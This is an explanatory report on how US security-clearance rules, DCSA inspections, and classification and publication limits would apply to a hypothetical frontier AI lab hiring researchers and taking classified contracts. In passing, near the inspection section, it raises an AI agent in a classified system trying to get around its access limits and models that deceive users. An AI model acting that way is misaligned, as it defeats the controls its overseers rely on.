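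A company can request a clearance for someone who has not yet joined only if that person will need classified access immediately on starting work. The company must have committed in writing to employ the person, and the person must have accepted in writing. The commitment must say that the job will begin within 45 days of the government granting eligibility at the level the work requires. The company therefore cannot submit requests for several finalists and hire whichever one is cleared first.

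A Secret clearance takes an average of 197 days, so a candidate who accepted an offer in January might not start until August. Few strong AI researchers would wait that long without another job. The lab would probably do better to hire the person immediately for unclassified work and, if the contract already required another cleared researcher, request the clearance then. It would, however, be paying someone who may never qualify for the job it most needs to fill.

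### Non-citizens

The rule requires companies to make "every effort" to keep non-citizens out of jobs that may require classified access. This applies to permanent residents (green card holders) as well as people on temporary work visas. The program's one exception is a limited access authorization, which is much narrower than a personnel clearance and lets a non-citizen see specified classified information for a specific government contract.

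DCSA can grant a non-citizen access to classified information only in rare cases. The person must have unique or unusual skills that are urgently needed for the contract, and no US citizen who has a clearance or could get one can be readily available. A senior official at the contracting agency must also approve. Non-citizens cannot receive temporary eligibility, so they must wait for the full decision.

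A limited access authorization never covers:

- Top Secret information
- nuclear information classified as Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data
- intelligence information
- communications security information
- information that the government has not approved for release to the person's own country
- information that a third country's government supplied, or whose disclosure to foreigners is prohibited

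It does not cover NATO information either, except that a citizen of a NATO country may see some for a specific NATO contract if that country certifies the person's clearance.

These exclusions would rule out much of the work that agencies want from frontier labs. A non-citizen could not use an authorization to help an intelligence agency analyze reports or to test a model against nuclear weapons data. A British researcher with rare expertise might qualify for a Secret defense project if the government had approved the information for release to the United Kingdom, but a Chinese researcher with the same expertise would almost certainly not, because the government would have to approve its release to China.

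It would also be hard for a lab to show that no suitable citizen was available. Many of its researchers may be exceptional by ordinary standards, but the lab would have to explain why the contract required a particular person. It would have a better case for the inventor of a training method that nobody else understood than for one of 50 engineers who could run the same tests.

For most non-citizens, the practical route to a clearance is to become a citizen first. A permanent resident can usually apply for citizenship after five years, but getting permanent residence may take many years. Until then, the person can work only on the lab's unclassified projects.

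### How many AI researchers this affects

No frontier lab is known to publish the share of its researchers who are not US citizens. The best-known estimates concern where researchers come from, and many of those from abroad have since become citizens.

MacroPolo, a former research group at the Paulson Institute, studied researchers with papers accepted at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, a leading AI meeting. Its *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024) inferred each researcher's country of origin from where they earned their first degree. By that measure, 38 percent of those working at US institutions came from China and 37 percent from the United States, so almost two-thirds had earned their first degree abroad.

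This measure is only a rough guide to who could hold a clearance. It counts a naturalized citizen who studied in Beijing as Chinese, and a Chinese citizen who went to college in Boston as American. It also includes university researchers. It covers only people who publish at a conference, and frontier labs publish less of their work than they once did.

According to the National Science Foundation's annual survey, people on temporary visas have earned more than half of US doctorates in computer science in recent years. This suggests that non-citizens make up a larger share of a lab's young researchers than of its lawyers or sales staff. The figure cannot be applied directly to a company's staff, because some of these graduates leave the country and others later become citizens.

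### What hiring law allows

Federal law limits a lab's ability to favor citizens in hiring. Under 8 U.S.C. 1324b, an employer with more than three employees generally cannot reject a "protected individual" because of citizenship status. Protected individuals include US citizens and nationals, refugees, people granted asylum, and most permanent residents, but not those who fail to apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible. People on temporary work visas, such as the H-1B, do not have this protection.

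The law allows an employer to require citizenship when it must do so to comply with a law, regulation, executive order or government contract. A lab can therefore require citizenship for a job that needs a personnel clearance, but it could not use one classified contract to justify requiring citizenship for its whole research staff. For an unclassified job, the lab could choose a citizen over an equally qualified non-citizen, but it could not choose a less qualified citizen over a protected permanent resident.

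A lab that reads security rules too broadly could be sued over its hiring, for example if it required citizenship for jobs that involved no classified information. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had refused to hire refugees and asylum recipients because it wrongly believed that export-control law required this. The department dropped the case in 2025, so the case did not settle whether SpaceX had broken the law.

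National origin is separate from citizenship. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars employers with 15 or more employees from rejecting someone because of where they or their family came from. A lab that expects clearance applications from naturalized citizens from China to be slow cannot turn them away for that reason. The law does let an employer refuse someone who has not met a security requirement the government imposes on the job. The safest approach is for the lab to state the clearance requirement, offer the job to the best eligible candidate and leave the security judgment to the government.

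### The example lab needs 60 cleared staff

Suppose the example lab wins a contract to test its models on Secret data that requires 60 cleared engineers and researchers. Assume that 240 of the lab's 3,000 employees have the right skills, and that a third of those 240 are non-citizens, as in the company as a whole. Of the citizens, 10 percent would decline to apply, and the government would refuse 5 percent of applicants. All these figures are invented.

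The citizenship requirement would exclude 80 of the 240 employees from the contract, except any who received a limited access authorization. Of the 160 citizens, 16 would decline, leaving 144 candidates for 60 places. If the government refused three of the first 60, the lab could nominate three others. It would fill every place from its existing staff, and the 80 non-citizens would keep their ordinary jobs.

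The delay could be a bigger problem than the exclusions. At the September averages, the team would take more than six months to complete, although temporary eligibility might let some members start sooner. The lab could not clear the other 84 willing candidates as a reserve.

The result depends most on how many people have the right skills. If only 90 did, and half were non-citizens, about 38 people would be cleared under the same assumptions, 22 fewer than the contract needed. The lab would have to train other citizens or hire from outside, and candidates who already had clearances would have a large advantage.

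### The example lab must clear every core model researcher

Now suppose the government requires a clearance for everyone who designs or trains the lab's main models. Assume this covers 500 researchers and the rates of declining and refusal stay the same. The share of non-citizens among these researchers might match the company's overall share of one-third or be higher, so the table shows both cases.

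| | One-third non-citizens | One-half non-citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Core model researchers | 500 | 500 |
| Non-citizens | 167 | 250 |
| Citizens who decline to apply | 33 | 25 |
| Citizens whom the government refuses | 15 | 11 |
| Researchers cleared | 285 | 214 |
| Researchers shut out | 215 (43%) | 286 (57%) |

Most of the loss comes from the citizenship requirement rather than the background checks. If 90 of the 300 applicants in the first column were naturalized citizens, and the government refused 20 percent of them instead of 5 percent because of family abroad, the pool would lose about 14 more people, compared with the 167 already lost to the citizenship requirement. Limited access authorizations would be too rare to make much difference.

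The share of citizens who would decline is the least certain assumption. Some researchers might object to military work, questions about their private lives or the reporting duties of a clearance, and competitors without such a rule would be eager to hire them. If 30 percent of the citizens declined instead of 10 percent, the lab would lose 67 more applicants in the first column.

The lab could move the excluded researchers to other work, but it would have to replace them from a smaller group of candidates. It would also have to keep its main projects running while hundreds of clearance applications were pending, unless the government allowed a transition period.

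The lab could not impose this rule on its own, because it could not request clearances for researchers who had no classified work, and requiring citizenship for their jobs could violate section 1324b. A lab that only wanted to protect its model weights could still run its own background checks and restrict access by role, as long as it did not use citizenship or national origin to decide whom to trust.

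## How does the government inspect cleared companies and enforce the rules?

DCSA inspects cleared companies through recurring security reviews and gives each company a rating. If a company fails to protect classified information, DCSA can require it to fix the problem, bar it from new classified contracts or revoke its facility clearance. The agency does not have enough staff to review every company on schedule.

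At a frontier lab, a review would cover classified information and the people and systems that handle it. It would not normally cover the security of the lab's unclassified model weights or what its models can do.

### From notice to visit

According to GAO, Department of Defense guidance sets a baseline of one review every 12 months for companies that store classified material or operate under a foreign ownership remedy, and every 18 months for the rest. DCSA can review a company earlier or later depending on risk. Its 2024 guidance treated a facility as a higher risk if, for example, it worked on technology that foreign adversaries target, or if it was under foreign influence and had gone more than 18 months without a review.

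The example lab keeps no classified material at its offices, but it would still be on the 12-month schedule if DCSA had required a remedy for the sovereign fund's stake.

DCSA usually gives notice of a review but can arrive unannounced. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, it can examine employees and "all areas and receptacles" under the company's control. Inspectors can look inside a cabinet not approved for classified storage if a company representative is present. They must make every effort to avoid unnecessary intrusion into employees' personal effects.

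These powers extend beyond rooms where classified work takes place, so inspectors could enter a lab's research floor or server room. Section 117.7 does not specify whether an ordinary laptop counts as a receptacle. In a review, DCSA must verify that the company is protecting classified information and following the rule, a stated purpose narrower than the power to search.

One industrial security representative can review a small company in a day if it has no classified material on site. Reviewing a large company takes longer and may require a team, including specialists who check its classified computer systems.

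The reviewers go through the company's internal processes with its staff, following classified work from the start of a task to delivery, which DCSA calls "contract deliverable lifecycles". According to DCSA's *Security Review & Rating Process*, they also discuss "approach vectors", the routes a spy might use to reach the company's information, and check whether the company has defenses against them. They confirm that it has fixed problems from earlier reviews and advise it on improvements.

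At the example lab, a reviewer might ask an engineer how a classified test result gets from the government site to a cleared colleague. The reviewer could also compare the engineer's foreign travel with the lab's reports and check that the two excluded directors had received no classified board papers.

### Interviews and records

A cleared company must cooperate with official reviews, investigations into the protection of classified information, and background investigations of its current and former employees. It must also arrange for investigators to interview employees in private during normal working hours.

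If investigators ask, the company must also provide relevant personnel files, supervisors' files, security records and insider threat records. The insider threat records can include material from the cybersecurity and human resources departments. The same duty covers any other records the company holds about a person under investigation, even if it keeps them at another site.

For a lab, this could mean handing over logs of what an engineer did on unclassified research computers, or a manager's notes about a dispute with that engineer. The records don't have to involve classified work, but they must concern the person or matter under investigation, so this duty alone would not give investigators a reason to collect the lab's research plans.

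### How DCSA rates a company

After the review, DCSA rates the company superior, commendable, satisfactory, marginal, or unsatisfactory. The rating covers compliance with the rule, management support, security awareness, and participation in the wider security community.

DCSA first decides whether the company is in "general conformity" with the rule. Slides from DCSA explain that a company meets this test only if reviewers find none of the following:

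- a critical vulnerability
- a serious vulnerability that is systemic
- a serious security issue

A failure to comply with the rule is a vulnerability if someone could exploit it to get unauthorized access to classified information or systems. A company in general conformity receives at least a satisfactory rating. DCSA has also added a numerical score to the process. The slides list scores of 90, 70 and 50 alongside the satisfactory, marginal and unsatisfactory ratings.

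The slides also limit the number of isolated serious vulnerabilities. The limit is zero for a company without safeguarding approval and one for the first tier of companies that have it, presumably as a condition for the higher ratings. If so, the example lab could lose a commendable rating over one serious lapse, while a company with a vault of Secret documents might keep its rating after the same lapse.

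Reviewers have some discretion. The slides give examples of how a company can meet each criterion but allow other ways of meeting its intent. Industry members of the program's advisory committee have complained about inconsistency between DCSA's regions. According to the Information Security Oversight Office, the agency replied in March 2026 that it wanted a consistent process but would accept different outcomes based on risk.

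The rating determines how soon DCSA follows up:

| Rating | Follow-up |
|---|---|
| Satisfactory or better | Written exchange within 15 days about vulnerabilities and 30 days about administrative findings |
| Marginal | Formal compliance review within 120 days |
| Unsatisfactory | Formal compliance review within 30 days |

### What goes wrong most often

In September 2025, companies had 1,032 open vulnerabilities. GAO found that five categories accounted for about 82 percent of them:

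| Category | Share of open vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Procedures, including those for insider threat programs | 22.4% |
| Security training and briefings | 19.8% |
| Decisions and records about who has classified access | 15.7% |
| Reporting | 13.3% |
| Information system security | 10.8% |

These figures are inconsistent with Jones's claim that most inspection findings concern reporting, although they include only problems that companies had not yet fixed. They suggest a lab with excellent computer security could still do badly if it neglected briefings and access records. About 78 percent of the vulnerabilities had been open for 90 days or less, but one had been open for more than 1,000 days.

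DCSA separately tracks security violations, which are failures to follow the rule that could reasonably result in the loss or compromise of classified information. It recorded 815 violations that were open at some point in fiscal 2025. Most were data spills, in which classified information reaches an unclassified system. By the end of the fiscal year, DCSA and the companies had closed 576 of the violations, after an average of 67 days.

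Companies reported most of the violations themselves, which is encouraging, but it also means the total depends on how willing and able they are to find their own mistakes. A company with no reported violations could have excellent security, or it could be failing to detect violations.

### Supervision from a distance

Companies that keep nothing classified on site may deal mainly with the National Access Elsewhere Security Oversight Center, which DCSA set up in 2019. The center lets field staff concentrate on companies that have classified material or systems. It does not take companies under foreign influence, and DCSA may also exclude companies that support critical programs or technology. The example lab would therefore probably stay with a regional office, even though its engineers see classified information only at a government site.

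DCSA has given different figures for the number of facilities the center handles. An agency overview puts it at about 5,000, or 40 percent of the program, while officials told GAO that the center was set up to advise up to 4,500. Part of the difference may reflect a real change in the number, because facilities move in and out of the center's caseload as their circumstances change.

In June 2025 the center had 11 government employees and 47 contractors. It advises companies and monitors them with a program that uses automated commercial and government data to produce alerts for the regions to investigate. It also conducts remote security reviews, which DCSA planned to increase from 100 in fiscal 2025 to between 800 and 1,200 in fiscal 2026, with eight staff borrowed from the regions. Even 1,200 reviews would cover less than a quarter of the center's facilities.

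### From corrective action to revocation

When DCSA finds a vulnerability, it normally gives the company a deadline to fix it and checks the result. If the company fixes the vulnerability, it keeps its clearance.

The next step is invalidation, which DCSA can impose when the company breaks the rule, or its circumstances change, in a way that affects its ability to protect classified information. This could happen at the example lab if the sovereign fund gained a veto over major decisions and the lab failed to agree with DCSA on a remedy.

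Invalidation is temporary and gives the company a chance to correct the problem. Meanwhile, the company cannot bid on or win new classified contracts, and it can continue existing classified work only if the contracting agency agrees. An agency that relied heavily on a lab's model would have a strong reason to agree, so invalidation might do less immediate harm to that lab than to a supplier the agency could easily replace.

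DCSA can revoke a company's clearance if the company is unable or unwilling to protect classified information, or cannot comply with the rule's security requirements. The company must then return its classified material to the contracting agency or dispose of it as DCSA instructs. A lab that had trained a version of its model on classified data would presumably have to surrender or destroy that version. Section 117.9 does not set out an appeal process for a company that loses its clearance.

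Administrative termination is a non-punitive way to end a clearance. DCSA can use it when a company no longer needs classified access, after consulting the contracting agencies concerned. The company must return or dispose of its classified material, as it would after a revocation.

### How many companies DCSA reaches

DCSA completed 4,634 security reviews in fiscal 2025, down from 4,692 the year before. It completed only 49 in fiscal 2021, when the pandemic led it to monitor companies remotely instead.

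The agency has given several different figures for its coverage:

| DCSA document | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Request for resources, June 2023 | Enough resources to oversee 25 to 30 percent of cleared industry |
| Staffing assessment, June 2023 | 40 percent of facilities |
| Report on the program, January 2024 | About one-third of the reviews required in fiscal 2023 |

Different denominators may explain some of the gap. In fiscal 2023, DCSA was responsible for 12,519 facilities, of which 9,611 were due for a review. It completed 3,618 reviews, equal to 29 percent of all facilities or 38 percent of those due. The second figure is still somewhat higher than the "one-third" in DCSA's own report.

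By the same calculation, the reviews in fiscal 2025 equaled about 37 percent of all facilities. GAO does not report how many reviews were due that year. If the number was the same as in 2023, DCSA completed just under half of them.

GAO also gives no fiscal 2025 totals for ratings, invalidations or revocations, and DCSA officials told GAO that they produce no annual report on trends. The closest available figure is DCSA's undated statement that 99 percent of facilities are in general conformity. This suggests that marginal and unsatisfactory ratings are rare, but it is weak evidence of good security across the program, because DCSA does not review most facilities in a given year and a company can be in general conformity despite isolated vulnerabilities.

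### What DCSA's own staff say

For its April 2026 report, GAO held 12 focus groups with 80 of DCSA's regional staff, about 24 percent of that workforce. In each of the four regions, it met separately with industrial security representatives, with cybersecurity and counterintelligence specialists, and with managers. It chose the non-managers at random from both more and less experienced staff. GAO also interviewed officials and industry representatives and examined DCSA's records.

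All 12 groups said that more staff would reduce risk or that shortages kept the agency from meeting its requirements. Ten said that long gaps between reviews increased the risk of problems. DCSA officials separately told GAO that they had found 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for every year a review was delayed. This supports the groups' view, but GAO does not explain how DCSA calculated the figure or say whether the companies it reviewed late were riskier to begin with.

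Eight groups considered in-person visits critical, and all 12 criticized remote supervision. They described the center as understaffed, slow to answer companies and ineffective at reducing risk. One participant called every facility that came back from the center "a mess". Regional staff may disproportionately see the center's worst cases, but the center's leaders agreed that they lacked staff. They also said it was easier to count outputs such as alerts than to measure improvements in security.

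Half the groups said many insider threat programs were ineffective. One participant recalled asking a five-person company about its program and being told, "Well, we look at each other and that's it." Half also said inadequate self-inspections were usually a sign of other problems.

The focus groups are good evidence of the problems inspectors encounter, but they don't show how common each one is. GAO counted a theme if even one person in a group raised it. Participants also had a stake in the findings because they were describing their own workload.

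In 2023 DCSA proposed three levels of new investment to the under secretary's office that supervises it. The largest would have added 436 field staff, more than doubling the field workforce. The office had adopted none of them by September 2025. Its officials told GAO that DCSA had not supplied enough data or tied the request closely enough to policy requirements.

### An old computer system and its replacement

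DCSA staff told GAO that the National Industrial Security System, which holds the agency's records on cleared companies, was slow, often unavailable and difficult to search. The system also has no back button. Military departments also have trouble seeing whether the companies on their classified contracts are following the rule.

Companies can submit only one change at a time, and industry representatives said approval could take a year. This could be especially inconvenient for a frontier lab that raises money, replaces directors and creates subsidiaries in the same year, because DCSA's records might be two changes behind the lab's actual ownership structure.

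DCSA began developing a replacement in April 2024 and plans to spend about $163 million on it. The first part is for assessing foreign influence at defense contractors, including those without clearances, and the core records on cleared companies come last. GAO found that DCSA had written the requirements without consulting its regional staff, the military departments or industry, although its user agreement called for users to contribute. Staff in three focus groups recalled that DCSA had asked for their views on the current system too late to use most of them.

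### The response to the criticism

The Department of Defense accepted all four of GAO's recommendations in a letter dated April 1, 2026, which GAO reprinted. The department promised that DCSA would:

- document what analytical tools its regional offices need by September 26, 2026
- study how to manage its staff shortage and present a plan by December 31, 2026
- begin a review of the remote oversight center before the end of the fiscal year and report within six months

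The department also agreed to consult users throughout the development of the new computer system, but did not say how.

The options for dealing with the shortage of inspectors include changing how often DCSA reviews companies, automating administrative work and expanding shared classified computing services. The letter contains no commitment to add inspectors. Longer intervals between reviews could bring the schedule closer to what DCSA can manage, but having fewer overdue reviews would not in itself make companies safer. If the agency's estimate of how vulnerabilities grow is right, longer intervals would be safest for companies with little classified work.

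DCSA is also giving companies more responsibility. Since January 2026, companies that follow DCSA's procedures have been able to approve their own open storage areas, where classified material can remain outside a safe. A separate pilot, Operation Torch, would transfer more security review work to contractor personnel.

### What an inspector could judge at a frontier lab

DCSA is best placed to judge how a lab protects classified information. Its reviewers could check who had access to a classified test, whether each person needed that access, and how the lab controlled the results. If the lab had further trained a copy of its model on Secret data, it would presumably have to treat the new weights as Secret, and DCSA would check the system that held them.

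The original weights would still be unclassified, even if they were almost identical. Inspectors who noticed that too many employees could copy them might advise the lab to restrict access, but that weakness alone would not violate the rule. A lab could therefore earn a superior rating while leaving its most valuable unclassified model poorly protected.

Controlled unclassified information is a partial exception. During a security review, DCSA can assess how a company protects this information if a classified contract covers it and DCSA has told the company what criteria it will use. The assessment might cover a version of the model the lab built for an agency under such a contract, but not weights the lab created for itself.

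Some of DCSA's ordinary work could still help protect unclassified weights. Its counterintelligence staff know how foreign spies approach American companies, and its 2023 threat report listed software among the three most targeted categories of technology. A briefing on recruitment tactics could help a researcher recognize an approach, whatever the spy wanted to steal. DCSA does not claim any competence in securing model weights in its description of the review process, but some of its cybersecurity specialists may have relevant skills, since many of the same access controls protect classified files and model weights.

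DCSA also does not claim in its description that it can evaluate what a model can do. None of the four rating areas covers whether a model can help someone build a weapon, deceive its users or break into computers. A review, like the lab's own self-inspection, would check how the lab protected its test results, not whether the results were right.

Security and model behavior would be hardest to separate if an AI agent worked inside a classified system. The specialists who examine the system's security controls could check that the limits on what each user can access also applied to the agent. But nothing in DCSA's account of its reviews indicates that it would test whether the model behind the agent would try to get around those limits.

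## What could a cleared AI lab still publish?

A cleared lab could publish most of its commercial research without asking the government. A facility clearance does not make the lab's own work secret, because the government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it.

A lab with a classified contract must keep classified information out of its publications, and it usually needs approval to release even unclassified information about the contract. Safety reporting would probably be restricted most, because the lab could test a model against classified questions and then be unable to publish the results.

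### What the government can classify

Before authorized officials can classify information that a company developed outside a classified contract, they must apply two tests from section 117.13 of the rule, in eCFR's *Classification*:

- Incorporation: the information "must incorporate classified information to which the contractor was given prior access."
- Ownership or control: the information must belong "partially or wholly" to the government, be under its control, or be something that the government produced or had someone produce for it.

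Suppose researchers at the example lab find a cheaper way to train large models. They used the lab's own money and computers and had no classified information. Their method fails both tests, so the government could not classify it, even though the lab has a Secret facility clearance and 20 of its other engineers work with Secret data.

The rule does not join the two tests with "and" or "or", but each uses the word "must", so the natural reading is that the information has to meet both. The ownership test applies either way, because the same section repeats it as a limit on everything the government classifies under Executive Order 13526.

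That order, the White House's *Classified National Security Information*, has a similar ownership test but no incorporation test. An official can therefore classify government information that contains nothing previously classified, as long as it falls into a listed category and meets the order's test of damage to national security. One category is "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security." The rule covers partly government-owned information more explicitly than the order does, because only the rule includes the words "partially or wholly".

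These differences would matter most for government-funded unclassified research. If an agency funded a lab's unclassified study of deceptive AI and found the results alarming, it could argue that the lab had produced the study for the government. The order might then allow an official to classify the study, while the rule would apparently prevent this unless the study incorporated information that was already classified. The official's authority comes from the order, so the lab should not count on the rule's narrower wording. For research that a lab funds and conducts itself, the order and the rule lead to the same result.

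The order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security", and from using classification to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. If they have significant doubt about the need to classify something, they must leave it unclassified. However, under the order, this rule on doubt creates no rights that a court can review, so a lab would mostly depend on officials to apply it properly.

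The government can also restrict technology without classifying it. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, it can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret even if the government has no stake in the invention. Export controls can limit what a company shares with foreigners. The Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the administration ordered Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using two of its models, and that Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all customers. The article does not connect that order with Anthropic's facility clearance.

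### How secrecy reaches a lab's own documents

Most of a lab's classified documents would be classified derivatively. An engineer who paraphrases a Secret report in a new memo must mark the memo Secret and add their name, the source and the date when the classification ends. If the memo draws on several sources, the engineer uses the latest date among them. Under the order, information normally stays classified for 10 years if the official who classified it cannot set an earlier date, but that official can extend this to 25 years.

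A lab's own discovery can be classified from the moment the lab makes it. The contracting agency can supply a classification guide, which lists the classified elements of a subject and their levels. If a guide classifies all weaknesses in a military planning system, and the lab uses its model to find a new one while working under the contract, the lab must mark the finding as classified even though no official has seen it.

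In its instructions for the contract security specification, the Department of Defense calls the form the "principal authorized means" of giving a contractor classification guidance. DCSA can let the company help draft or revise it. A lab that wanted to keep publishing would benefit from doing this before signing the contract. It could ask the agency to state that the model's architecture, its original weights and the lab's own safety tests are unclassified.

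When only a small part of a document is classified, companies must put that part in a separate addendum whenever possible. A lab could write a 40-page technical report with a two-page classified addendum instead of classifying the whole report. It would still need approval to publish the 40 unclassified pages if they concerned a classified contract.

A lab might also discover something outside its contract that it believes the government may need to classify. The lab must then protect the information as if it were already classified, mark it as awaiting a decision and send it to the agency with an interest in the subject. Under the order, that agency has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

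This could be awkward for the example lab, which has no approval to store classified material at its offices. If its researchers found the result on ordinary research computers, the lab would have to ask the government where to keep it. The wait could also be unnecessary, because the government might have no power to classify a result that belonged entirely to the lab. However, a lab would have to submit a result only if the lab itself believed there was reason to classify it.

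### Unclassified information that needs approval

Under section 117.15(h)(8), a company cannot release "unclassified information pertaining to a classified contract" to the public without prior review (eCFR, *Safeguarding classified information*). This is the restriction a lab's communications staff would encounter most often, and it extends to sales brochures and reports to shareholders. Item 12 of the contract security specification contains a matching restriction and names the office that reviews proposed releases (Department of Defense, *Contract Security Classification Specification*, 2018).

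The lab's request must state the approximate release date and where the information will first appear. If the lab later develops new information on the same subject, it must get approval for that too. Section 117.15(h)(8) sets no time limit for the government's answer, so a lab with a conference deadline or a planned model launch would need to apply early.

Unless the agency specifically prohibits it, the lab can announce some facts without approval:

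- that it has received the contract, and what the contract is for in general terms, if the subject is unclassified
- the type of contract
- its total value, unless the figure would reveal the level of effort in a sensitive research area or classified quantities of weapons
- whether the lab will hire or dismiss staff because of it
- information that the government has already approved for release

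Section 117.15(h)(8) does not define "pertaining to". If the example lab supplied the same model to the public and to a defense agency, a general paper about the model would probably not pertain to the agency's contract. A paper about how well the model summarized military documents clearly would. A paper on summarizing long documents, based partly on lessons from the contract, would be a harder case. The agency can authorize other disclosures in a specific agreement with the lab, so the lab could ask the agency to settle such questions in writing.

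A separate defense procurement clause can impose a wider restriction, even on contracts that involve no classified information. *Disclosure of Information* (2016), part of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, bars a contractor from giving anyone outside its organization unclassified information about "any part of this contract or any program related to this contract" unless an exception applies. An earlier version, in the supplement's *Solicitation Provisions and Contract Clauses* (2013), exempts information that the contracting officer has approved, information already in the public domain, and certain research projects that the contracting officer has determined to be fundamental research. A lab that wants its researchers to publish government-funded work should seek the fundamental research determination before the project begins.

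Even declassification does not give a company permission to publish. The company must still submit declassified information for public release review.

### Nuclear weapons information

Nuclear weapons information is the main exception to the ownership test. The Department of Energy can classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, the category for nuclear weapons and related subjects, even without a government contract.

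Section 117.13 still cites 10 CFR 1045.21 for this power, the provision's number in the Code of Federal Regulations' *No comment policy* (2013). It is now section 1045.90 in eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can make the decision, and must do so in writing. The department must then publish a notice in the Federal Register, which does not have to reveal any details.

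New information can become Restricted Data only if its release can reasonably be expected to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security." The Department of Energy presumes that basic science, including mathematics and physics, is unclassified, and that detailed designs of nuclear explosives are classified. It also considers whether the information is already widely known and whether publication would benefit the public.

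The rules on Restricted Data could affect even an AI developer with no clearance. Suppose a lab's model correctly worked out a detail of a nuclear weapon from public sources. The lab's record of the answer could contain Restricted Data, and anyone who has such material must get the Department of Energy to review it before releasing it to the public. But the lab's staff might not know enough about nuclear weapons to tell that the answer was correct.

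People with access to Restricted Data also cannot confirm or expand on information in public sources that they suspect is classified. If a journalist published a model's answer about a weapon and asked the lab whether it was accurate, a cleared engineer who knew would have to decline to comment.

### How a company challenges a classification

A company that thinks information is wrongly classified first asks the contracting agency to correct the classification. If the agency does not, the company can submit a formal written challenge that describes the issue, gives its reasons and recommends a correction.

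If the company has no written answer after 60 days, it must ask its security agency (DCSA for most companies) for help. If the contracting agency has not responded after 120 days, the company can appeal through the Information Security Oversight Office to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which reviews disputed classification decisions. Section 117.13 mentions this appeal only for cases where the agency fails to respond. The executive order is broader, because it requires agencies to tell people who challenge a classification that they can appeal agency decisions to the panel.

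The government cannot punish a company for challenging a classification. However, until the dispute ends, the company must protect the information at its current level or the level the company proposes, whichever is higher. A lab that disputed the classification of a safety finding could wait four months before it could appeal, and could not publish the finding while the dispute continued.

Challenges involving nuclear information follow a separate procedure. The agency that receives the challenge must respond within 60 days. The challenger can appeal to the Department of Energy if the response is unsatisfactory or has not arrived within 180 days, and can also go directly to the Department at any time.

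These procedures deal with classification. If an agency agreed that a paper was unclassified but refused to approve its release, the challenge process would not obviously help, and section 117.15(h)(8) provides no appeal.

### Five publications at the example lab

This table applies these rules to five things the example lab might want to publish. The answers are inferences from the rules, and a real contract could change them.

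| Publication | Who decides | What could appear |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture paper from the commercial side | The lab | The whole paper |
| Model fine-tuned on classified data | The contracting agency | The general method, if the agency approves; probably not the weights |
| Safety evaluation with classified questions | The agency responsible for the questions | The fact of the test and a general result, if the agency approves |
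| Flaw found during a classified deployment | The agency for what the lab learned there; the lab for what it finds independently | A description of the flaw without the classified circumstances |
| System card | The lab, except for material from classified work | The lab's own tests and any approved statement about government tests |

### An architecture paper

An architecture paper describes how a model is built, including how its layers pass information to one another. If the lab's commercial researchers did the work without government money or classified information, the lab alone decides whether to publish it and doesn't need to show it to the agency or DCSA first.

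The answer could change if an author also worked on the classified contract. Suppose a cleared engineer learned at a government site that a certain design failed on a classified type of sensor data. A warning about that failure in the paper could disclose classified information even if it didn't name the agency or the sensor. The lab would need to remove the warning or ask the agency to review it. Cleared employees' personal agreements may also require them to submit some of their own writing for government review.

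### A model fine-tuned on classified data

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on new data. Section 117.13 does not mention weights, so whether they are classified would depend on the contract's classification guidance. The case for classifying weights trained on classified data is strong, because a model can memorize passages from its training data and reproduce them later. Under the rule, classified information stays classified when it is put into a new form, and model weights could plausibly count as a new form.

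The lab might argue that the tuned weights reveal nothing classified, perhaps because it trained the model only to follow the format of military reports. It could challenge the classification on that basis, but could not release the weights while the challenge was pending. The lab would also need to be careful about using the tuned model to train another one. If the tuned model's answers carried classified information into a public model, the lab would have disclosed it.

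The lab could probably publish some general findings about fine-tuning, such as that a slower training schedule helped the model retain its earlier skills. Even if such a finding were unclassified, the agency would have to approve its release because it came from a classified contract. If the lab later made the same discovery in a commercial project, without using anything from the contract, it could publish that result without approval.

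When the contract ended, the lab would have to return any information the government had provided or the contract required it to deliver. Unless the agency objected, the lab could keep copies for two years. It would need permission to keep them longer, and could argue that they contained its proprietary data or would help its own research. A lab that planned to study the tuned model years later would therefore need to ask for permission before the two years ran out.

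### A safety evaluation with classified questions

If a test used classified questions to check whether a model can help someone build a weapon, the agency responsible for the questions would decide what the lab could say about the test. If the test involved nuclear weapons data, the Department of Energy would also need to review anything the lab wanted to release.

Even a score can reveal sensitive information. If the lab published the model's result on each question, a reader who could put similar questions to the model might learn which of its answers were right. An overall score would reveal less. A statement that the model stayed below a danger threshold would reveal less still, but it would also be harder for outside researchers to check.

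Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, shows how little may reach the public. Anthropic said in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that the agency evaluated its models for nuclear and radiological risks and shared only high-level metrics and guidance with the company. Anthropic did not publish the results.

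Anthropic and the agency also developed a classifier, which the company described publicly in August 2025. Anthropic reported that it separated worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96 percent accuracy in preliminary tests. The work suggests that an agency can help a lab build a safeguard without making every detail of it secret.

No agency has the power over privately generated biological information that the Energy Department has over privately generated nuclear information. If the lab wrote its own biological questions with outside scientists, using no classified information or government money, it would own the questions and the results, and the government could not classify them under the executive order. The lab might still choose to withhold dangerous details. If an agency supplied the questions, it would control what the lab could release.

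More testing may move into classified settings. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements support testing in classified environments, according to Edwards's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements with CAISI.

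A June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to share the assessments with developers "as appropriate," which leaves the government free to withhold an assessment from the lab that built the model. The order also says that its provisions on frontier models do not authorize mandatory government approval before a release, so a poor classified assessment would not by itself prevent the lab from releasing the model.

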